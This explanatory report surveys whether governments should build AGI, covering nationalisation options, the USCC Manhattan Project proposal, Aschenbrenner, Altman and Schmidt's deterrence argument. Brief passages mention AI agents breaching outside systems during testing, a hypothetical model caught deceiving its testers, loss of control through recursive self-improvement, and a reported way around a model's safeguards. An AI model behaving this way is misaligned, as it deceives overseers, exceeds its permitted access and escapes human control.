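# Should a Government Build AGI? State-Led Programmes and National Control of Frontier AI

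## What would it mean for a government to pursue AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are leading the attempt to build it. They raise the money, choose what to train and mostly decide who can use the result. Governments increasingly regard these systems as a national security matter, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to any intelligence agency, including a hostile one. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that private leadership is unusual for such a technology, since states were far more involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

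By late 2026 some of the AI companies were themselves asking for more state control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested giving the US government authority to block the training or release of a model. That would be a large power, but Anthropic would still own and pay for its models. In public debate, people tend to confuse this kind of control with a government laboratory trying to reach AGI before China does, which is very different.

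### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these systems at a given time, and can also refer to the companies that build them.

Such a model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number, and training adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished numbers are the model weights. They are easy to steal, and whoever copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Developers also need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and software around them, both to train a model and to run it. Compute is bulky, expensive and hard for a government to hide.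 Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper measures progress with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, with 100 per cent counting as AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human thinking is not very general. An AI might equal a well-educated adult some time before it could replace specialists in most fields, so two governments racing to build AGI could disagree about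 whether anyone had built it.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply the term to systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the present course will probably end in catastrophe. The route from AGI to superintelligence would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If this happened quickly, a short lead at AGI could soon become a long one, which is why some people think of AGI as a finish line.

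### Degrees of state control

Who owns a company is a poor guide to who controls its models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of June 2026, argues that the questions that count are who has custody of a system, who may release it, who has access and who has the last word. The question of who pays belongs beside them. Typical answers look like this, running roughly from the least intrusive arrangement to the most:

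| Arrangement | Who decides what to train | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Company | Company; state testers may get early access | Customers the company chooses | Company |
| Binding regulation | Company, within legal limits | Company | Customers, except for uses the law forbids | Company, including compliance |
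| Procurement | Company; the state specifies what it orders | Company, sometimes with a copy on secure state systems | The state on contract terms, plus other customers | The state for what it buys |
| Security requirements | Company | Company, under state rules on storage and staff | Customers the state has not barred | Company, unless the state subsidises it |
| Shareholdings | Company's board; the state only if its shares carry votes or a veto | Company | Customers the company chooses | Investors and taxpayers |
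| Compulsory orders | Company, with state work first | Company | The state first, others after | The state for its orders; the company for lost business |
| Single state-directed project | Project leadership | Project | Whomever the government admits | Mostly taxpayers |
| Full ownership | The state | The state | Whomever the state admits | Taxpayers, including any buyout |

When cooperation is voluntary, a company is formally free to refuse. The US executive order of June 2026, for example, offers companies a voluntary 30-day process for showing a model to federal agencies before release, and requires no licence. However, the Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access.

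Companies cannot opt out of binding regulation. It can range from a duty to report large training runs, through advance approval and renewable licences, to a ban on training above a set size. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 fall between these extremes. Besides the blocking power, they include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The companies would bear the cost, and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects that start-ups cannot absorb such fixed costs as large laboratories can.

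A government that buys AI gains some control over how it is used before it gains any over how it is trained. It may have a model installed on its own secure systems, or pay for one built to order, but the seller can attach conditions. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to US agencies but excluded its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, and the dispute in early 2026 was over who sets the limits on lawful uses.

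A state can require companies to protect model weights with vetted staff, guarded buildings and networks with no outside connection, and it can classify research so that nobody may publish it. Companies have reasons to accept some of this. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a US policy research organisation, that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. But clearance rules also limit who may work on a model, so the state could in effect choose the team at a company whose best researchers are foreign.

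Shareholdings do not fit neatly into this ordering. A minority stake of 10 to 25 per cent gives some influence and a majority gives effective control, but a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions, can matter more than a large ordinary holding. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes advocates of non-voting shares, which would pass AI profits to citizens, and of golden shares, which would let a government intervene when public safety is at risk. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that any state holding should be passive and sit in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, because a government cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority all at once. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Without votes, such a stake would give the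 government less control than an ordinary licensing law would. It would still give taxpayers an interest in the company's survival, and Kalash warns that a stake could turn into a bailout.

A government can also compel a company to fill its orders instead of negotiating. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, lets the US president require companies to put government orders for national defence ahead of those from other customers. Ownership of the company does not change, and it keeps its model weights.

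The government itself decides what to train only in a state-directed project, and it then matters a good deal which part of the government decides. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but sets out how one might be governed. A civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would have to approve each step by a supermajority: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before anyone gives the model access to more systems or data. The president could order a halt, and a junior technician could order a brief one. A project run by the president alone would fall in the same row of the table.

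A government could pursue AGI without taking over existing developers. Barnett and Scher list three routes: nationalising those developers, setting up a separate state laboratory, or forming a partnership with private firms. Several countries could also run a project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership with allies, in which several parties would share decisions over one training cluster, partly because other states may see a purely national project as a threat to their security.

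Full ownership is nationalisation in the traditional sense. The state acquires the company, along with its model weights, liabilities and future costs. It may buy out the shareholders to reduce their resistance.

### Control without ownership

A government could gain control of frontier AI development without taking over any company, by reserving compute for its own project. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the US government might reserve them. It would compel suppliers to accept its contracts on grounds of national defence, then use its power over the distribution of essential materials and facilities to direct chips and data-centre capacity to its project. Other companies could no longer get enough of either to train a frontier model, so the effect would be close to a ban on private frontier training.

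She adds that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act appears to allow this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The companies would also still hold the weights of every model they had already trained, and the method would be less effective if frontier training came to need far fewer chips.

Compute is also a point of control after training, because most companies run their models on someone else's machines. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, after Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers may become a kind of regulator.

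### Soft nationalisation

The August 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, by Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, named this kind of gradual control. It lists thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe, and predicts that the US government will combine and tighten them as its security concerns grow, with a full takeover as a last resort. Cheng and Katzke argue that frontier AI, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, is unlike any previously nationalised industry, and that the government can get the control it wants more cheaply than by taking it over.

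In one of their invented scenarios, the United States learns in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. It responds by requiring laboratories to devote resources to military AI, demanding security clearances for key researchers, restricting the export of research, placing government representatives on company boards and issuing permits for advanced chips. None of these measures would transfer ownership of a company to the state, but together they would leave its managers few large decisions to make alone.

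Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the term covers too much. They argued that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them partly nationalised, and that a person who would happily accept inspections might oppose them under that name. Cheng and Katzke largely conceded the point. The term works better for an accumulation of contracts, security rules, shareholdings and legal pressure that moves real decisions to the state without a formal takeover, so a single reporting rule does not qualify.

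A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* at the forum LessWrong argued that if the US government became alarmed enough about superintelligence, it would overcome the legal and economic obstacles and fully nationalise the companies, or do something indistinguishable from it. The reply was that the government cares about specific kinds of control, such as control over cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and that owning the companies might add little. The two positions are closer than they sound, because soft nationalisation leads to something that looks like full nationalisation if nothing stops it. They differ over how frightened officials will become, and how soon.

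### Using AI, controlling its builders, and racing

Governments can have different aims in any of these arrangements. A government may only want to use AI, in tax offices and hospitals as well as in armies, and it may build models for that purpose. *Build AI by the People, for the People* argues for a US programme, funded and directed by the government, to develop reusable models in the public interest. Such a programme involves neither taking over AI companies nor racing to build AGI.

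Another aim is to control those building AGI, often to slow them down. A government can do this with a licensing law, without training any models itself.

Racing means trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before anyone else to gain an advantage over other countries. In Barnett and Scher's version, which they call the US National Project, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic development, works to hold other nations back, and tries to build AI far smarter than human experts. One possible goal is a military lead so large that no rival could resist. They describe this scenario because they think it is likely, but they consider it too dangerous to attempt. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, warns that a national bid for exclusive control of AGI would provoke rival states. He opposes a Manhattan Project-style race for dominance, but not every government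 role in AI.

These aims are easily confused because the same measures can serve more than one of them. Controls on chip exports and better protection for model weights help a country that wants to stay ahead. Barnett and Scher observe that they also help a country that wants to be able to stop AI development, and that merging all the developers into one project might make stopping simpler because fewer parties would have to coordinate. Foreign governments that see such measures have to guess why they were taken. According to the Cairo Review, the greatest danger is that Washington and Beijing will each interpret the other's tighter control as preparation for military use.

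### The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons

Supporters and critics both compare a state-led AGI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, or to Apollo, which put Americans on the Moon. Each programme cost about half a percent of US GDP in its peak years, so both comparisons convey scale, as well as a state's hurry to outdo a rival. The Manhattan Project adds secrecy, a weapon, and the fear that Nazi Germany would build it first. Apollo suggests a display of national ability for the whole world to see.

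Neither programme began with a large commercial industry already doing the work, which is the main reason Cheng and Katzke call the Manhattan picture unrealistic. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dislikes the nuclear analogy because AI chips, unlike atomic bombs, are also used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. The name could also do harm before any project has produced a model. Barnett and Scher expect other nations to see a "Manhattan Project for AI" as an attempt to build a threatening weapon, and think China might respond by joining the race or threatening sabotage.

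## Who wants a state-led AGI project, and why?

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created this bipartisan commission in 2000 to advise it on the national security effects of trade with China. The proposal was listed first among the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

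Others want the state to take charge for reasons that have little to do with beating China, and some of them would probably dislike the commission's plan.

### The commission's plan

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items in what the commission calls the AI ecosystem. DX is the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, so a chip maker would have to fill the programme's orders before any with the lower rating or none.

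Neither measure would create a government laboratory. Companies would still build the models, with public money and priority access to chips, so the plan is more like a very large defence contract than the wartime project it is named after. The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, which agency would run the programme, or who would hold the finished weights. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission stressed partnerships with business but gave no specific investment strategies.

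The goal is unclear too. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, which is closer to superintelligence. A government paying contractors to build AGI would need to know which standard applied.

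The commission offered very little argument for any of this. Its report of nearly 800 pages mentions AGI only in the few passages that recommend racing to build it. The chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues more generally that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made the same point to Reuters. This is a reasonable argument for wanting to lead in AI, but it doesn't establish that AGI is such a technology or that anyone is close to building it. Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence for that.

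Some of the chapter's findings also weaken the case for an emergency programme. In late 2024 the commission judged that the United States led in AI models and total compute, that it and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having mixed success. The chapter also lists the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps. A defender could reply that the American plan would pay private companies instead of replacing them, and that the chapter credits Chinese state support with real successes, including the atomic bomb of 1964 and large gains in scale in some industries. But the commission didn't make that argument or explain why the private effort that had produced the American lead would fail to keep it.

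The proposal soon stopped being the commission's top recommendation. In February 2025, two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still discussing it in an interview with Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). By that November, the leading recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. AI was still part of the argument for a big technology programme, but Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes that programme as mainly about quantum technology.

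The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to weights. The AI proposals in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, are defensive. They include independent security evaluations of Chinese models in sensitive American uses, and a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China show that their sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme. The idea has lost priority, but the commission has not necessarily withdrawn it. Schriver and Kuiken were still on the commission, by then as chair and vice chair, so the change of emphasis was not due to their leaving.

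### Aschenbrenner's argument

Five months before the commission's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a far fuller argument for a government project. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher, and his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is partly a forecast. He expected the question of an AGI Manhattan Project to be going round the Pentagon and Congress by 2026 or 2027, and Washington to decide in favour. He also thought that it should. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

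1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. They would then automate that research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards.
2. Superintelligence would be militarily decisive. A country with even a modest lead could overwhelm its rivals, as the US-led coalition overwhelmed a large but technologically outdated Iraqi army in 1991.
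3. The companies cannot protect their secrets. Their security is that of ordinary technology start-ups, so China could steal the weights, or the research insights behind them, and wipe out the American lead.
4. The government must therefore run the project. Aschenbrenner imagined something like a joint venture between the state, the cloud providers and the AI laboratories, with the core researchers working at a secure site.

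He also argued that a secure lead would be safer, because the leading country could slow down for a few months at the most dangerous point without being overtaken. It probably couldn't do that if a rival were only weeks behind.

Aschenbrenner based the timing in this argument on extrapolation. He estimated that the compute used for leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that each year better algorithms roughly tripled what a unit of compute could do. Together, these give roughly a tenfold annual increase in effective compute, or 10,000-fold over four years. He compared this with the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which he described as a jump from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright secondary-school pupil, and asked what another jump of similar size would produce.

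Events since 2024 have mostly supported the claim that AGI is near. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a forecast that companies could train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. That is nearly fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed for hardware. She also notes that OpenAI's o3 model scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, only months after its predecessor scored 2 per cent. Models have since scored far higher. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a system that can take over AI research, and even high test scores are only indirect evidence of that ability.

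The evidence for military value is mixed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes company disclosures that AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Software that can do this by accident is plainly of interest to a military. The Pentagon showed such interest in early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during the contract dispute with Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. But nobody has shown that the advantage would be decisive. The Iraqi army that lost to a technologically superior force in 1991 had no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds. A rival might also act before the gap opened. Schmidt and his co-authors raised this objection to the commission's plan, writing that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Semafor's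 *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence*, 2025).

The claim about secrets looks stronger than it did in 2024, but the new evidence also complicates the conclusion. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes the alleged method as distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Some Chinese developers reportedly collected those outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

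The developers posed as customers, so a guarded building and vetted staff, which are meant to stop a spy from copying the weights, would not have stopped them. A company could check more carefully who is buying access. A state project could sell no access at all, but it would then have to do without the revenue that now helps pay for frontier development. Distillation also makes a decisive lead less likely, because a lead is hard to keep while a model is on sale if a rival can recover much of its ability from its answers.

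The step from these premises to a government project is the weakest part of the argument. If AGI is near and would be militarily decisive, and the companies cannot keep it safe from thieves, then someone must protect the weights and the research much better. The state could do that by imposing security requirements, as described earlier, and leave the companies to decide what to train. To justify a state-run project, Aschenbrenner needs his further claim that private executives should not command something so powerful, however good their security is. That claim is about who should hold power, so better evidence of Chinese theft would not strengthen it.

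Aschenbrenner's forecast of how Washington would react has not come true so far, although some of the dates he gave have not yet passed. The United States came closest to the general alarm he expected in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning of existential risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to slow down. As Lau and colleagues recount, the administration responded with a voluntary accord with the companies, signed by a president who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. An official who accepted all of Aschenbrenner's premises would have asked for much more than a voluntary accord.

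### Altman's concession

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a government project to build AGI could be the better arrangement, even though it might absorb his company. On 28 February 2026, he took questions on X about a deal he had just made with the Pentagon during its dispute with Anthropic. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026), Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the agreement, but said it had done so to calm a fight that could damage the whole industry. Part of the danger was that the government might nationalise an AI laboratory.

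Altman said he didn't know whether nationalisation would happen. He said he had thought about it and that AGI might be better as a government project, but Futurism quotes him as adding that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

Supporters of a state project can quote this, but it is weak evidence for their case. Altman gave no reason for thinking the government would do better, so his remark doesn't support the arguments about safety or the race with China. He also had good reason to sound cooperative at the time. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that in the same session he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal. Only an independent company can make that promise, and if AGI had been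 a government project, OpenAI would not have existed to make it.

The technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton discussed the episode on their podcast *Hard Fork*. Roose worried that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a "dress rehearsal" for nationalisation, and Newton thought that Altman did not want the government to take over the AI companies, at least not yet. Newton's reading of the remark seems the most likely. Altman could think a public project would be better in principle and still prefer to keep his company.

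### The democratic argument

On 30 October 2026 the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called in the news outlet Zeteo for the United States to nationalise the AI companies because oligarchs should not control them. The commission, by contrast, wants the United States to get AGI before China and is content to pay private companies to build it. On Ackerman's view those companies' owners are the problem, and a DX rating would make them richer and give them first call on the country's chips. His case also does not depend on AGI being near, because a few very rich men would still control a technology that many people rely on even if AI never improved again.

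The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had made a related case in the Guardian on 23 August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). They recount that the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, feared what Google and Meta would do with AI under commercial pressure, and presented their new laboratories as uniquely trustworthy. Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies then succumbed to the same market incentives. If they are right, another private laboratory with better intentions would probably do the same, and a change of ownership is the obvious remedy. However, they propose nationalisation only if investors turn away from the two companies.

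People who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a sovereign wealth fund to take 50 per cent of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and his co-author agree with the senator that the concentration of wealth and power among technology oligarchs is the most urgent risk from AI, but they reach a very different conclusion about what to do. Another essay on the same site, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, asks whether the country should entrust AI solely to a small group of technology companies. A public option would operate alongside the private companies, much as a public broadcaster operates alongside commercial ones, but it would not give the public a say in what companies like OpenAI do.

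David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned against both public stakes and nationalisation in June 2026, just as Trump was hinting that he liked the idea of stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Trump's hint should give supporters of the democratic argument some pause. They want control to pass to the public, but a nationalisation law would pass it to whoever runs the executive branch. Ackerman's conclusion therefore depends on having some way to hold that person to account.

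### Four reasons, four institutions

Advocates give four separate reasons for putting the state in charge: to win a race, to keep secrets, to prevent an accident and to make AI answerable to the public. Someone can hold all four at once, as Aschenbrenner nearly does, but they call for different institutions.

A government that mainly wants to get AGI before its rivals needs a programme office with a large budget, authority to sign contracts quickly and priority access to chips. The commission asked for roughly that. The office would judge itself by how soon it had AGI.

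Protecting secrets doesn't require a single state-led project. A security agency could enforce the requirements described earlier at every frontier company, and add checks on customers, while the companies kept competing. A single project would have fewer sites to guard, but it would put everything worth stealing in one place.

People who want state control for the sake of safety need an institution that can stop the work and is independent of anyone whose career depends on finishing it. In 2023 the entrepreneur Charles Jennings argued that the United States should nationalise key parts of AI under a new "Humane AI Commission", as *What AI nationalization could really look like* notes. In Hastings-Woodhouse's more detailed proposal, technical teams would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple, and whenever the model showed one of a listed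 set of dangerous abilities. These reports would go to auditors and risk monitors as well as to the project's leaders, and staff would have a protected channel for dissent. Most importantly, the leaders would keep the option of abandoning the attempt to build AGI quickly if the evidence showed that it could not be done safely. A programme "dedicated to racing" would probably struggle to keep that option open.

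Public accountability requires disclosure, because legislators, courts and journalists cannot supervise a project that they are not allowed to know about. This conflicts with the secrecy that a race and good security seem to require. Public accountability also doesn't guarantee safety. A reader's comment on *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* distinguishes two ways in which AI could end up with goals its makers did not intend. The first is political, when rivals in an arms race fail to coordinate and cut corners, and nationalisation might help with that. The second is a technical failure, which could happen just as easily in a democratically governed project.

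Suppose the US government has a new model ready for use, its testers have caught the model deceiving them, and intelligence agencies think China is three months behind. A programme office set up to win would want to use the model at once, and a security agency would not object as long as nobody could steal the weights. A safety board would stop the work and accept the loss of the lead. An elected committee would want a public debate, which would reveal to China that the model existed and that the Americans were afraid of it. Someone would have to decide in advance which of these bodies could overrule the others, but the commission's recommendation provides only for the programme office.

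## What is Eric Schmidt worried about?

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, thinks a national project to build AGI first would endanger the United States long before it succeeded. He expects that China would see an American bid for exclusive control of AGI as a threat to its survival and would act to stop it. He also thinks a government rushing to win would take risks with systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Yet he has been asking Washington to spend more on AI since at least 2021.

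He set out the argument most fully in March 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The three were responding to the commission's recommendation, but the idea also had support inside the administration. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had just described the country as "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", as Nolan (2025) notes in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*.

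### The case against an AGI Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and his co-authors object to what they call the monopoly strategy, in which one project tries to secure sole control of advanced AI. Success would bring a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so complete that it would cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents and let its holder decide their fate. They distinguish this from a lesser kind of dominance, which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but leave nuclear deterrence intact.

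China would have two reasons to fear an American attempt at a strategic monopoly. If the project succeeded, Beijing would have to accept whatever terms Washington set, and if the Americans lost control of what they had built, China would suffer along with everyone else. An American promise to be generous in victory, or to be careful during development, would address only one of these fears.

The project would also be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites and full of chips that the government has redirected under the Defense Production Act. Many of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, and excluding them would drive them abroad. Putting the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary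 construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

They therefore expect China to act before the project is complete, perhaps first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattack. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because each side can disable the other's projects. In one of their scenarios, the United States pulls ahead without being attacked and keeps control of its systems, but never reaches superintelligence. China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States has angered China further and gained very little.

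The danger of an accident comes mainly from recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that anyone who did this at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control. Yet officials who feared defeat might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the original Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

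This is a strong argument against a bid for strategic monopoly, but that is not quite what the commission proposed. It asked for contracts with private companies and priority access to chips. The desert compound is closer to the secure site that Aschenbrenner imagined. A defender of the commission could fairly complain that the argument misdescribes its proposal, though the programme's name alone might alarm Beijing.

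The historical evidence is mixed on whether a rival would act rather than just protest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its bomb in 1964. They also cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. It is a better precedent, but Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation.

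The argument applies to private projects as well as state ones. Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim at superintelligence. A private laboratory close to success should frighten China for much the same reasons, since Washington could commandeer the result. A state project would make the intention clearer and probably cause the crisis sooner. By the same reasoning, a government laboratory meant only to keep up with the companies should be much less provocative, as should an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the consortium only briefly, because it has attracted less interest from policymakers.

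### How much government the alternative needs

The alternative has three parts, all of which need an active government: deterrence between the great powers, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, and competitiveness.

Deterrence would require US intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI projects closely enough to notice a bid for dominance, and to have cyberattacks ready to disable it. Washington would also have to leave its own projects open to the same surveillance and cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. They want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their data centres. They also want a clear ladder of escalation, and inspections that would distinguish a threatening project from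 an ordinary commercial service.

The second part, called nonproliferation, would reach much further into the industry. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and even trusted firms would have to report every resale or relocation. Inspectors would visit data centres, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and chips could switch off automatically if they were in the wrong country. The government would test whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause such harm.

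Hendrycks and colleagues want enough security to stop well-financed terrorists and employees who might leak the weights, but not enough to keep out China. They think keeping China out could take years, drive away foreign researchers and make sabotage more likely. They disagree sharply with Aschenbrenner, whose case for a government project rests partly on the need to keep secrets from Beijing. Under their approach, China may steal American models, which many people in Washington would find hard to accept.

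Competitiveness includes subsidies for domestic chip factories, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut the West off from new AI chips. It also includes secure supplies of drones, more military use of AI, and easier immigration for AI scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues clearly do not object to large state programmes as such. In support of the chip factories, they cite with approval the Manhattan Project's heavy investment in uranium enrichment as well as in bomb design.

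They recommend "light-touch legislation", a middle course between no government involvement in domestic AI and nationalisation. The term reasonably describes what AI developers would face, since the companies would still own their models and decide what to train. It is less apt for the rest of the plan, which includes chip inspectors, factory subsidies and a standing capacity for sabotage. The US government would presumably also have to know whether an American company was about to start recursive self-improvement, because China might hold the government responsible.

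### Schmidt's record since 2021

Schmidt has consistently asked for public funding for AI. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in March 2021 recommended a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on developing the technology (Hetzner, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his written statement to a Senate forum in November 2023, he asked for $32 billion for non-defence AI research, to match Cold War spending as a share of the economy. He also warned that the US armed forces could lose their technological advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

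His views on regulation have changed more. In May 2023, as Hetzner reports, he told NBC that nobody outside the industry understood AI well enough to set reasonable limits, and that he would prefer an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a race to the bottom. By November he was telling senators that there should be capability thresholds at which people would stop and consider what to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* went further and proposed compulsory government testing. The paper still reflects some of his earlier doubt, as it rejects licences for AI developers on the grounds that best practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to identify it.

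At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Schmidt called for countries to agree on boundaries for AI (Tang, 2025, *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*). That September he complained that Americans were preoccupied with AGI. He said China was "not pursuing crazy AGI strategies" because its companies could not raise money so freely, so it was applying AI to everything from consumer apps to robots. He concluded that Americans, while they chase AGI, had better "also be competing with the Chinese" in everyday uses (Mint, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt feels US is lagging in the AI race*). As the "also" implies, he was not telling American companies to give up on AGI. Two months earlier he had predicted specialised "AI savants" in every field within five years (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*).

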